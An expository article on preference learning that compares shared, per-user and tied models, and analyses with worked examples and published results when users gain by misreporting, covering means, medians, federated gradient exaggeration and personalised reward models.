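# Shared and Per-User Models in Preference Learning, and the Incentive to Misreport

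## The setting: what users report, what is learned, and who can gain from a false answer

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a model to what people say they like, then applies that model to cases nobody has judged. The judgments come from people rating films, picking the better of two chatbot answers, scoring search results or flagging posts. Recommendation feeds, search engines, content moderation and language model training all rely on preference learning.

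The designer of such a system can fit one model for everybody, a separate model for each person, or something in between, such as one model per group. This choice is usually debated in terms of accuracy, since a shared model is trained on more data and a personal model can fit tastes that few others share. The choice also affects honesty, because it determines whose outputs a person's answers can influence, and so what that person could gain by answering falsely.

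Economists study incentives of this kind in mechanism design, the search for rules under which people do well by revealing what they privately know. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, were to their knowledge the first to bring the subject into a general machine learning framework. Researchers have since studied it in recommender systems and in federated learning, where many parties train a model together by sending updates to a central server without sharing their raw data. For language models, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who label training data as strategic agents once they understand how the system combines their answers.

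### From query to output

The process has the same steps in all these fields. The system presents a user with queries, which can be anything a person can judge, such as a film, a pair of answers, or a word that a moderator might ban. The user's answers, true or false, make up the user's report. A fitting procedure then searches for the model that minimizes a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the reported ones. The fitted model produces outputs such as a ranking, a feed or a reply.

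For example, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The query was the chatbot's reply, and the report was the user's click in response. The updated model also answered people who had never clicked either button.

*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) defines honest answers in terms of a user's preferred model, the one the user would most like to see in use. An honest answer is the one this model would generate, perhaps with some random noise. In linear regression, for example, a query is a list of numbers and the preferred model is a list of weights, so the honest answer is the weighted sum of the numbers plus a small error. A user who wants to mislead the system can answer every query as some other model would.

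Assuming that each user has a fixed preferred model is a strong idealisation. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that one person's preferences change with the task, with urgency and with growing expertise. Someone who likes terse answers on Monday and long ones on Friday can report both preferences truthfully. But without a fixed preferred model, there would be no standard for measuring what a user gains from a false answer.

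### Shared, per-user and tied models

A system fits a shared model, or global model, to everyone's reports and applies it to everyone. According to Gârbacea, this is the dominant practice for language models. Developers collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by how much people prefer them. They then train the language model to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gârbacea objects that the result suits an "average user" who does not closely resemble any real person.

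A per-user model (also called personalised or local) produces outputs for one user only, but it may use other people's data to do so. For example, a film service may show every subscriber a different list and still compute each list from millions of other people's ratings. A per-user model is isolated if the system fits it only to that user's reports.

Tied models combine the two by learning a shared model and per-user models together, with a penalty on the gap between them. As Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, this lets the system rely on the shared model for users who have given few answers, and mostly on a user's own answers once they have given many. A pooling weight λ, from 0 to 1, expresses how far the system pulls each user's model towards the shared one. At 0 each user has an isolated model,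 and at 1 everyone has the same one. The shared model can also be useful on its own, because some decisions, such as which posts a platform removes, apply to a whole community.

### What strategyproof means

A rule for turning reports into outputs is strategyproof if no user can do better than by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Suppose that each user reports one number. Let tᵢ be the value that user i truly wants, rᵢ any other number that the user might report, r₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else, and f the output that user i cares about. The rule is strategyproof if, for every user and every possible set of reports,

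|f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ| ≤ |f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ|.

The left side is the distance between the output and the user's wish after an honest report, and the right side is the same distance after a false one. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, work with a condition of this form. It makes honesty the best policy even for a user who doesn't know what the others will report, and it requires neither payments nor any check on the answers. But as Huang and colleagues note, a rule that ignores every report is strategyproof, so any serious proposal must also show that its outputs are accurate.

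Exact strategyproofness is often out of reach, and *Strategyproof Learning* therefore uses a graded version. A rule is α-strategyproof if honesty leaves the outcome at most (1 + α) times as far from the user's preferred model as the best false report would:

‖f(hᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ‖.

Here tᵢ is a whole model, hᵢ denotes the honest answers it generates, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between two models. With α = 0.1, an honest user ends up at most 10 per cent further from their preferred model than they would with the best possible lie. With α = 0, the rule is strategyproof. Farhadkhani and colleagues require the bound to hold only with high probability, up to a small error, and once the user has honestly answered enough queries, since no system can recover a preferred model from a handful of answers. They also let the liar see everybody else's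 data, which makes any guarantee stronger. Because the bound is a ratio, if some lie would bring the outcome exactly to the preferred model, honest answers must do so too, however large α is.

Both formulas assume that users judge an outcome by its distance from what they want. This is one form of single-peaked preference, in which a user has one best value and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees prefers 22 over 25, and 18 over 15.

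The restriction matters because of a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If voters choose among three or more alternatives and may rank them in any order, a deterministic rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous wishes must let one voter make the whole decision. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that if preferences are single-peaked and each person reports only a peak, there are strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike. The median of the peaks is a central example. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) builds on the same fact in its survey of rules for placing a facility, such as a library, along a street. Placing the facility is mathematically the same task as fitting one number to many people's reports.

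### Two motives for a false report

People misreport for two reasons, and the designs handle them differently. They may want to improve the outputs they receive themselves (the own-output motive), or to change the shared model or what other users receive (the other-output motive).

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the own-output motive with the Spanish fashion chain Zara. Store managers send stock requests to the central warehouse, and a regression model combines these requests with past sales to predict the coming week's demand. The managers' pay depends largely on sales in their own stores, so they would "frequently request quantities exceeding their true needs", especially when they suspected that the warehouse held too little of a top-selling article to satisfy every store.

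The evidence for this often-repeated story is thin. Caro and Gallien, two operations researchers who worked with Zara on its distribution system, reported it in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (2007) as their belief, without a measurement. They were describing the older manual process, in which managers did not know how much stock the warehouse held and a warehouse team reconciled their requests, typically by cutting them. A manager who expects a cut has a reason to ask for more. The new process still used the managers' input in the forecast, so the incentive could survive the change.

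An experiment with music gives better evidence for the own-output motive. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 participants listen to songs on a purpose-built player, and told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. Participants who were told that the algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" also used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it learned mainly from listening time. Pressing a button more often because it counts is hardly lying, and much of this behaviour may have helped the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said that they act strategically on real platforms. Some said that they ignore content they like so as not to receive too much of it, which is closer to false reporting.

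Users who are satisfied with their own feeds can still have a motive to misreport, because they may want to influence what others see. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani and colleagues consider activists, companies and politicians who want a recommender to spread their views or products. Verifying identities would not remove the problem, since real users also have preferences about what others see.

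Competitors can gain from making each other's models worse as well as from improving their own. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyzes firms that train a model together while competing for the same customers. Each firm's reward is the average error of the other firms' models minus a multiple of its own model's error. In this analysis, the firms often distort what they send so heavily that the collaboration becomes useless. The α-strategyproof formula does not cover this case. It measures how close a user can bring the outcome to their preferred model, so it fits a campaigner better than a firm that gains from its rivals' errors.

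When all users share one model, the own-output motive and the campaigner's motive lead to the same behavior. A user who wants stricter moderation for personal comfort and a user who wants it for the whole community both try to move the model to the same place, so a rule that makes honesty best for one also makes it best for the other. The own-output motive doesn't require ill will. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that participants who care only about their own accuracy can gain by exaggerating their updates to a shared average if their data differ enough.

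When each user has an isolated model, nobody can change other people's outputs by misreporting, because a user's reports affect only their own model. In designs between fully shared and fully isolated models, users who want to change their own outputs and users who want to change other people's may misreport differently. If a system ties each user's model to a shared one, a user who cares only about their own outputs may exaggerate just enough to offset other users' influence. A user who wants to move the shared model may accept worse outputs of their own, or open a second account to avoid them. If the system groups users, a false answer may also change which group a user is placed in.

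### Error, strategy and sabotage

Some wrong answers are mistakes, as when people misread a question or press the wrong button. These errors do not depend on what the system does with the answers, and they tend to cancel out over many reports. Strategic misreports are biased toward whatever outcome benefits the person reporting, so collecting more of them does not help. They also depend on how the system combines reports, so a designer who changes this can remove the reason for lying. Dekel and colleagues write that earlier researchers had built algorithms that tolerate random or hostile noise, while their own work aims to discourage people from adding noise.

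Strategic misreporting also differs from sabotage. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including the most harmful, and they design systems to withstand a limited number of such participants. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani and colleagues give two reasons why this defence does not suit strategic users. It usually assumes that the vast majority are honest, which fails if most people can gain by lying. It also often works by discarding outliers, and on a controversial subject these may be a minority that sincerely disagrees. The data alone may not show whether outliers are manipulative or sincere, since a user accused of manipulation can always reply that the answers were sincere.

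If a designer treats self-interested people as saboteurs, the available guarantees are those against Byzantine participants. Dorner and colleagues point out that these guarantees contain an error that depends on the fraction of participants who are hostile and does not shrink as more participants join. A designer who knows what self-interested participants want can instead set up the system so that honesty serves their goal.

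### Five users on one scale

A small example illustrates the two extreme designs. Five users each have a single-peaked preference over one number from 0 to 10. The number could set how much detail a chatbot puts into its explanations, with 0 for a one-line answer and 10 for a full derivation. The users' preferred values are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which have a mean of 5 and a median of 4.

| User wants | Distance from a shared value of 5 (the mean) | Distance from a shared value of 4 (the median) | Distance from the user's own separate value |
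|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The five users all want different values, so a shared value can exactly match what at most one of them wants. The mean matches none of their wishes, and the median matches only that of the user who wants 4. The other users have a reason to look for a report that would bring the shared value closer to what they want. Exaggerating can do this when the shared value is the mean, but when it is the median, a false report either leaves it unchanged or moves it further from what that user wants.

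If each user instead gets a separate value equal to their own report, honest reports put all five users at distance zero. Lying cannot reduce that distance, so the own-output motive disappears. The user who would like everyone to have 9 cannot bring that about, because their report sets only their own value.

This result requires each output to depend only on its own user's report and to aim at what that user wants. Zara's shipments did not meet the first requirement. Each store received its own shipment, but all the shipments came from one stock, so one store's request could leave less for another. The listeners who ignore songs they enjoy doubt that the second requirement is met, because they expect that showing they like a song will get them more similar songs than they want.

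## What is gained and lost in accuracy by pooling people's answers

We assume for now that everyone answers honestly. An isolated per-user model is fitted only to what its user wants, but even honest answers are noisy, and most people give few of them. Using other people's answers can reduce the noise, but it also pulls each user's model towards tastes that the user may not share.

### Estimating one user's taste

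The model is again estimating a single number, such as the chatbot's level of detail. A user who wants the value t gives n answers, and each answer equals t plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². The average of these answers has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so giving four times as many answers cuts it to a quarter.

Now suppose N users each give n answers. The noise in the average of all their answers has a variance of σ²/(Nn), which is close to zero in a large crowd. But this average estimates what the crowd wants. If the crowd's value lies a distance b from t, using the average for this user gives a squared error of about b², however many answers people give.

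The system can also blend the two, giving the shared average the pooling weight λ and the user's own average the weight 1 − λ. The expected squared error is then

(1 − λ)² σ²/n + λ² b².

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the bias. The sum is smallest at

λ* = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²),

where it equals (σ²/n) b² / (σ²/n + b²). The best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the answers contain some noise and the user differs from the crowd at all. It falls as the user gives more answers, and it is lower for users with unusual tastes.

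The table applies these formulas to two of the five users from the earlier example, in a large crowd whose mean is 5. The answers have a standard deviation of 2, so σ² = 4.

| User wants | Answers given | Squared error of own average | Squared error of shared average | Best λ | Squared error of best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
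| 9 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.1 | 16 | 0.006 | 0.099 |

When the user who wants 4 has given two answers, the best estimate puts two thirds of the weight on the crowd's average and the rest on the user's own. This cuts the error to a third of what the user's own average would give. With 40 answers, the crowd's average hardly helps. The two averages are equally accurate for this user at n = σ²/b² = 4 answers. For the user who wants 9, the crowd's average is less accurate than a single answer of their own.

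In practice b is unknown, since calculating it requires t. The system can instead estimate how far users typically are from the crowd and use one weight for everyone. If the five tastes are equally common in the large crowd, the average squared distance is 6.8, and with two answers each the best common weight is 0.23. The average error then falls from 2 to 1.55. For users who want 9, the error rises slightly, from 2 to 2.02, so using only their own answers would have been more accurate.

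The same weight determines how much a false answer changes other users' outputs. A person who shifts their own reported average by 1 moves every other user's output by λ/N.

### When one of the two extremes is nearly enough

If a designer uses whichever is more accurate, the user's own average or the shared one, the error is at most twice that of the best blend of the two.

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a much wider class of models. The paper compares purely local training with federated averaging, in which a server repeatedly averages the participants' updates into one shared model. It measures each user's excess error, which is how much worse the user's model predicts than the best possible model for that user. Let R² be the average squared distance between the users' best models and the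 mean of those models. The excess error is of order 1/n for local training and 1/(Nn) + R² for the shared model. The 1/n and 1/(Nn) terms correspond to the noise in the example above, and R² corresponds to the bias.

Chen and colleagues showed that no method's worst-case guarantee beats the better of these two by more than a constant factor. Which of the two is better changes when R² is about 1/n. A designer who doesn't know R can train both versions, test them on held-out answers and keep the more accurate one.

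The theorem assumes that users supply similar amounts of data and that the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss functions of large neural networks do not meet the second condition. The theorem also ignores constant factors, though a factor of two can matter a great deal in a real product. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two extremes suffice in practice.

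### Reward models with a few numbers per user

A reward model for a chatbot has to score any possible reply, so describing one person's taste takes far more than one number. When people disagree, a shared model may also have no good option. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one reply and 49 per cent the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's reply, which disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, or choose at random in proportion to the votes, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows who is asking could satisfy them all.

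Fitting a full reward model to each person would take a lot of data from each. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a compromise. A pretrained language model first turns each reply into a list of d numbers. A function shared by all users, called the representation, condenses these into k numbers, where k is much smaller than d. Each user has k personal weights, and the reward for a reply is the weighted sum of its k numbers. One of the k numbers might track formality and have a positive weight for one user and a negative weight for another.

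Separate linear models for N users need Nd weights. A shared linear representation needs dk numbers, plus Nk personal weights. The term that measures the complexity of the learning problem therefore falls from order Nd to order dk + Nk, ignoring logarithms. With d = 4,096, k = 8 and 1,000 users, sharing reduces the number of parameters from 4.1 million to about 41,000.

Park and colleagues then bound how much reward a user loses because the system had to learn their taste from limited data. Let N_p be the number of comparisons that each user supplies. Without constants, logarithms and a regularisation term, the bound for a linear representation is of order

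√( k(dk + Nk)/(N·N_p) + k/N_p ).

The part that comes from learning the shared representation, dk²/(N·N_p), shrinks as more users join. The rest depends only on k and N_p, so other people's answers cannot reduce it. A matching lower bound confirms that this is not just a weakness of the method. In the worst case, any method loses at least CΛ√(k/N_p), where C is a constant and Λ limits how poorly the comparisons cover the kinds of reply that would suit the user best. Halving this loss takes four times as many comparisons from the user, even if millions of others have already contributed. (For linear representations a gap of order √k remains between the two bounds.)

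These results require that the k shared numbers can express everyone's taste and that the users are diverse enough to reveal all k. If both conditions hold, the system can reuse the representation for a newcomer and has to learn only k new weights. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for rankings. When a few hidden features explain people's different tastes, each person has to compare far fewer items than if the system used only that person's answers.

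The best way to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters depends on the goal. Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population, including people who supplied no data. With a fixed number of raters, part of this bound remains even if each rater gives infinitely many answers, because those answers don't show how other people differ. The bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. This approach suits learning shared features, but Park and colleagues' lower bound shows that serving a particular person well still takes many answers from that person. Barreto and colleagues also find that a user-aware model may need more data than a shared one if everyone agrees, because there are more possibilities to rule out.

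### Measured accuracy of shared and per-user reward models

Experiments mostly support the theory that the gain from personal models depends on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, each with thousands of comparisons per user. Where users disagreed strongly, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36 per cent. Models trained separately for each user did well, and the best method that also learned from other users improved on them by up to 6 per cent. But two of the datasets used simulated people, and the designers of one deliberately gave them opposite tastes.

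The third dataset contained real people's judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. The five annotators each agreed with the majority 81 to 87 per cent of the time, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well. Park and colleagues also used judgments from the five most active annotators in this collection, with 5,373 training comparisons each, but found a statistically significant advantage for personal models built on the language model Llama 3 8B. Personal models may therefore offer a small gain that depends on the method.

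Average accuracy can hide poor results for people with unusual tastes. One simulated dataset used by Dong and colleagues included a user who agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The shared model failed to capture this user's preferences, and the method with the best average accuracy captured them only partly, while an isolated model succeeded. However, fine-tuning an existing reward model on individual users' preferences lowered its scores on general safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent.

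*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can choose between two replies of good general quality when only one meets a particular user's stated needs. A shared reward model picked the right reply in 59, 58 and 61 per cent of cases in three subject areas. GPO, a personalised method that learns to predict a user's preferences from a few examples, reached 59, 67 and 68 per cent. Another personalised method, PAL, stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The dataset has only one question per user, which is hard for methods designed to learn from several. General-purpose models that received no information about the user often did better than all of these, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 72 to 76 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal needs and what most people want, so a high score does not necessarily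 indicate personalisation.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for per-user models. It splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, then measures how much accuracy the deviations add on PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real people's judgments of chatbot replies. On Community Alignment, where the median user had 225 comparisons, removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs. Even users with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing from the deviations. For new users with only five comparisons, fitting a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, as one would expect when a model fits a few noisy answers too closely.

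The method works when users have strong personal tastes. On artificial users with conflicting tastes, a shared model scored 52 per cent and personal models 91 per cent. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed tastes in the PRISM data, personal models scored 88 per cent and the shared model 57. The real users may therefore have differed less, or less consistently, than their varied backgrounds suggest. Or the method may have missed subtler differences, because it relied on a frozen language model's description of each reply. Park and colleagues had found that personal models did better when training could also adjust part of the language model.

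Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code of LoRe, an earlier personalised method. The code formatted preferred and rejected replies differently, so a model could identify the preferred one from stray brackets and quotation marks. After they corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to 59 per cent, no better than the general reward model it started from.

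### Personal models from anonymous answers

The methods so far need to know which answers came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for the training data. Its system turns each recorded behaviour, such as a robot arm's movement, into a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's numbers from the preferred one's. It finds the few directions in which these differences vary most, and keeps each direction in both orientations, because one person may like what another dislikes. A new user compares some pairs of behaviours, and the system gives more weight to the directions that predict this user's choices.

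The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each version predicted correctly in four simulated tasks.

| Task | One shared reward model | Personal, anonymous training data | Personal, identified training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 70.2 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Reaching for one of four targets | 54.7 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Moving a humanoid body | 76.3 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Doing one of four kitchen jobs | 55.3 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

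These conditions favour personal models, since each simulated user cares about only one goal. Better predictions did not always lead to better behaviour. When Kalra and colleagues trained kitchen robots on the learned rewards, the robots did the job their user wanted in 66 per cent of attempts if the training data identified the users, but in under 5 per cent if the data was anonymous. Robots trained with the shared reward model never succeeded.

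No algorithm can determine from anonymous pooled answers alone which preferences belong to the same person. If half of a crowd prefers short replies and half prefers formal ones, the pooled percentages are the same whether the people who like short replies also like formal ones or dislike them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many different mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same pooled comparisons. Kalra and colleagues' system does not need to identify the true mixture because it asks each new user directly, but it therefore still has to link those later answers to the person who gave them.

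## One shared model: averages, medians and the price of honest reports

When a system applies one model to everyone, a user can improve their own outputs only by changing everyone's. How much a user can achieve with a false report depends on how the system combines the reports.

The simplest way to combine the reports is to take their mean, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose again that five users want 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The first four reports add up to 16. If the system accepts any number, the user who wants 9 can report 29, which brings the total to 45 and the mean to 9. A user must exaggerate by N to move the mean of N reports by 1, so on a scale without limits, even one user among millions can set the shared value if they know the total of the other reports.

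A closed scale removes most of this power. If 10 is the highest possible report, the same user can raise the mean only from 5 to 5.2. Among a million users, no one could move it by more than 0.00001. But exaggerating still helps slightly and carries no penalty, and many people may do it at once.

### When everyone exaggerates

Suppose each of the five users chooses their best report on the closed scale, assuming the others are honest. The users who want 2, 3 and 4 find the mean too high and report 0. The users who want 7 and 9 report 10. The mean of these reports is 4, and they form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by changing only their own report. The user who wants 4 has it, and the others already report the end of the scale that pulls the mean toward what they want.

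*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) proved that average voting on a closed scale always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same outcome. In equilibrium, users who want more than the outcome report the maximum, and users who want less report the minimum. Only a user who wants exactly the outcome may report anything in between. For n users with equal weight on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome is the median of their n true wishes and the n − 1 fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. For the five users on the ten-point scale, the fixed numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the median of all nine numbers is 4.

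Renault and Trannoy were interested in taxes that people must pay but may direct. French companies, for example, owe a training tax and choose which institutions receive it, so the overall split is a weighted average of the companies' choices. Average voting can protect a minority that majority voting would ignore. If three users want 1 and two want 9, the median of their wishes is 1, but the equilibrium under the mean is 4.

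The reports in that case are also 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, so a designer who sees only the reports cannot tell a crowd that wants 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9 from one that wants 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The shared value is reasonable for both, but the reports show little more than which side of it each person is on. If the system later used them to give each user a separate value, three users would get 0, which none of them wants.

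The outcome is also less reasonable if only some people exaggerate. If the users who want 7 and 9 report 10 while the other three stay honest, the mean rises to 5.8.

Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, extended the analysis to models with several coefficients, fitted by least squares (which minimizes the sum of squared errors) or one of many related methods. When reports are bounded, these methods also have exactly one equilibrium outcome, but it can be inaccurate. For a single shared value, the total squared error in equilibrium can be of order n times the smallest possible, even if only one user is strategic. Suppose that 99 users want 0 and one wants 0.1. By reporting 10, that one user moves the mean to 0.1 and makes the total squared error 100 times as large as under honest reports. The shared value is only a tenth of a point from what the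 others want, so a large ratio need not mean a large harm. For regression with several coefficients, Hossain and Shah showed that the ratio has no upper limit.

### Exaggerated updates in federated learning

Federated learning also often averages the updates that participants send. These are typically gradients, lists of numbers that describe how changing the model would affect the error on a participant's data. A participant can exaggerate by multiplying its gradient by a number greater than 1.

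Chakarov and colleagues first analyze a single averaging step. Each of N participants wants an estimate close to its own mean, and sends a noisy sample of it with variance σ². Let μ₁ be the highest of these means and μ the average of them all. If

μ₁(μ₁ − μ) > σ²/N,

the participant with the highest mean can reduce its expected squared error by multiplying its sample by some factor above 1. Exaggeration therefore pays when people's tastes differ by enough relative to the noise in the average. For the user who wants 9 in the five-user example, with σ² = 4, the best factor is about 3.07. It cuts this user's expected squared error from 16.8 to 2.2. A larger factor would amplify the noise in the user's own sample too much.

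These messages have no upper limit, and the equilibrium is worse than on the closed scale. Chakarov and colleagues find that if many participants can each choose a factor, they exaggerate on average. The shared estimate becomes biased and noisier, and everyone has a larger error.

A second example shows who gains and who loses when one participant exaggerates during training. Four participants want the values 0, 1, 2 and 0.5 for a single number x, and their losses are x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. The average loss is lowest at x = 5/4. If the first participant triples its gradient, as if its loss were 3x², training ends at 15/16 instead. The first participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, and the third participant's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The other two gain slightly because they also wanted a lower value, but the average loss goes up.

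Chakarov and colleagues propose to make exaggeration expensive. If mᵢ is the message from participant i, then at each step the server charges this participant

C × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other participants),

where C sets the size of the payments. Participants who send larger updates than the others pay, those who send smaller ones receive money, and the server keeps nothing. If everyone else is honest, honesty comes within a small margin of the best possible payoff, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

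In experiments with three participants, one of them multiplied its updates by up to 3. Without payments, it gained from exaggerating when the task was to recognize handwritten characters or predict the next character in Shakespeare, but barely gained when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. Large enough payments made exaggeration unprofitable in all three tasks.

The analysis allows participants to scale their updates up but not down. This is a serious restriction, because the rule rewards small updates and someone could earn money by shrinking theirs. Honest participants with unusual data may also have to pay, because a model that suits the majority leaves them with large gradients. Payments of this kind are hardly practical for a service whose users give feedback by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Chakarov and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a median of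 the updates, which reduced the effect of exaggeration.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

In the five-user example, no user can bring the median, 4, closer to what they want by lying. Suppose the others' reports stay fixed. For the user who wants 9, these are 2, 3, 4 and 7. The median of all five reports is then this user's own report if it lies between 3 and 4, and otherwise the nearer of those two values. An honest report yields 4, the closest to 9 that the user can get. Under the mean, an honest report yields 5, but the same user can obtain any value from 3.2 to 5.2 on the closed scale, and so can get closer to 9 by exaggerating.

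Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) proved in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that, under every strategyproof regression rule, the prediction for user i is the median of that user's report and two limits that depend only on the other users' reports.

The median is also group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport so that some of its members gain and none lose. To raise the median above 4, someone who wants 4 or less would have to report a number above 4, and would end up further from what they want. With an even number of reports, the system must always take the lower or always take the higher of the two middle ones. If it averaged them, the result for two users would be the mean, which they can manipulate.

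The plain median belongs to a larger family, Moulin's generalised medians, which take the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers called phantoms. Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule for one shared number that treats everyone alike has this form. The designer can set a policy by choosing the phantoms. For example, with five users, five phantoms at 0 and one at 10 make the result equal to the lowest report, so the value rises only if all five users want it to.

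If the phantoms are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the result for the five users is 4, the same as the equilibrium under the mean. The two always agree, because Renault and Trannoy's formula describes this same generalised median. A designer who likes the outcome the mean produces with strategic users can therefore compute it directly from honest reports. Users then have no reason to exaggerate, so their reports show what each of them wants. Hossain and Shah prove that the regression methods they study also have such a counterpart, a strategyproof rule that turns honest reports into the equilibrium outcome.

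### Absolute errors instead of squared errors

Most models make different predictions for different people. Suppose each user has publicly known features, such as the difficulty of the question they asked, and reports one private number, such as how many examples they want in the answer. A linear model predicts this number from the features, using the same weights for everyone.

The mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute errors. This difference also matters for models with features. When a system minimizes squared errors, reports further from the model pull it harder, so users can gain by exaggerating. When it minimizes absolute errors, a report pulls equally hard at any distance.

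Dekel and colleagues proved that minimizing absolute errors is group strategyproof if each person supplies one number and cares only about the prediction for their own case. The set of allowed models must be convex, meaning any blend of two allowed models is also allowed. Linear models meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. The system must also use a fixed rule to choose among models that fit equally well.

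When the system minimizes squared errors, anyone whose prediction differs from what they want can bring it closer by lying. Dekel and colleagues showed this for every loss whose slope grows without limit. A loss that grows more slowly than the absolute error can also make lying worthwhile. Suppose that four people want 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the system minimizes the sum of the square roots of the errors. It chooses 2 if everyone is honest, but if the person who wants 6 reports 4, it chooses 4, which is closer to what that person wants.

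Chen and colleagues found that users still can't gain by lying if the system gives them different weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports, and adds a convex penalty that discourages extreme models. Moulin's phantoms are equivalent to such a penalty. But a small change to the loss can make lying worthwhile. Quantile regression, which penalizes errors above and below the prediction differently, gives no one a reason to lie when the model is a single shared number, but Chen and colleagues give an example with features in which someone gains by lying.

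All these guarantees concern the own-output motive. They are also enough to stop a campaigner when the model is a single shared number, but not when it uses features, because a user can then change other people's predictions without improving their own. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the system fits a line to two users' reports and gives each user the value the other reported. The rule is strategyproof because neither user can affect their own prediction. Yet each determines the other's prediction, so both can get what they want if each reports the value the other wants.

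### Several answers from one person

People who rate films or compare chatbot replies usually give many answers, and minimizing absolute error then no longer guarantees that honesty is in their interest. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which two people each judge three cases and the model must predict the same number for all six. The first person's true answers are 1, 1 and 0, and the second person's are 0, 0 and 1. Predictions of 0 and 1 fit equally well, and the fixed rule for ties selects 0. If the first person instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the prediction becomes 1, which is wrong on one of their cases rather than two, so their average error falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

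Dekel and colleagues fix this by replacing each person's answers with the predictions of the model that best fits them, then fitting the shared model to these replacements. In the example, the first person's answers become 1, 1 and 1 whether or not they lie. If the model is a single number, or a line through the origin with one feature, this method is group strategyproof and its total absolute error is at most three times the smallest possible. No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple, even with only two people.

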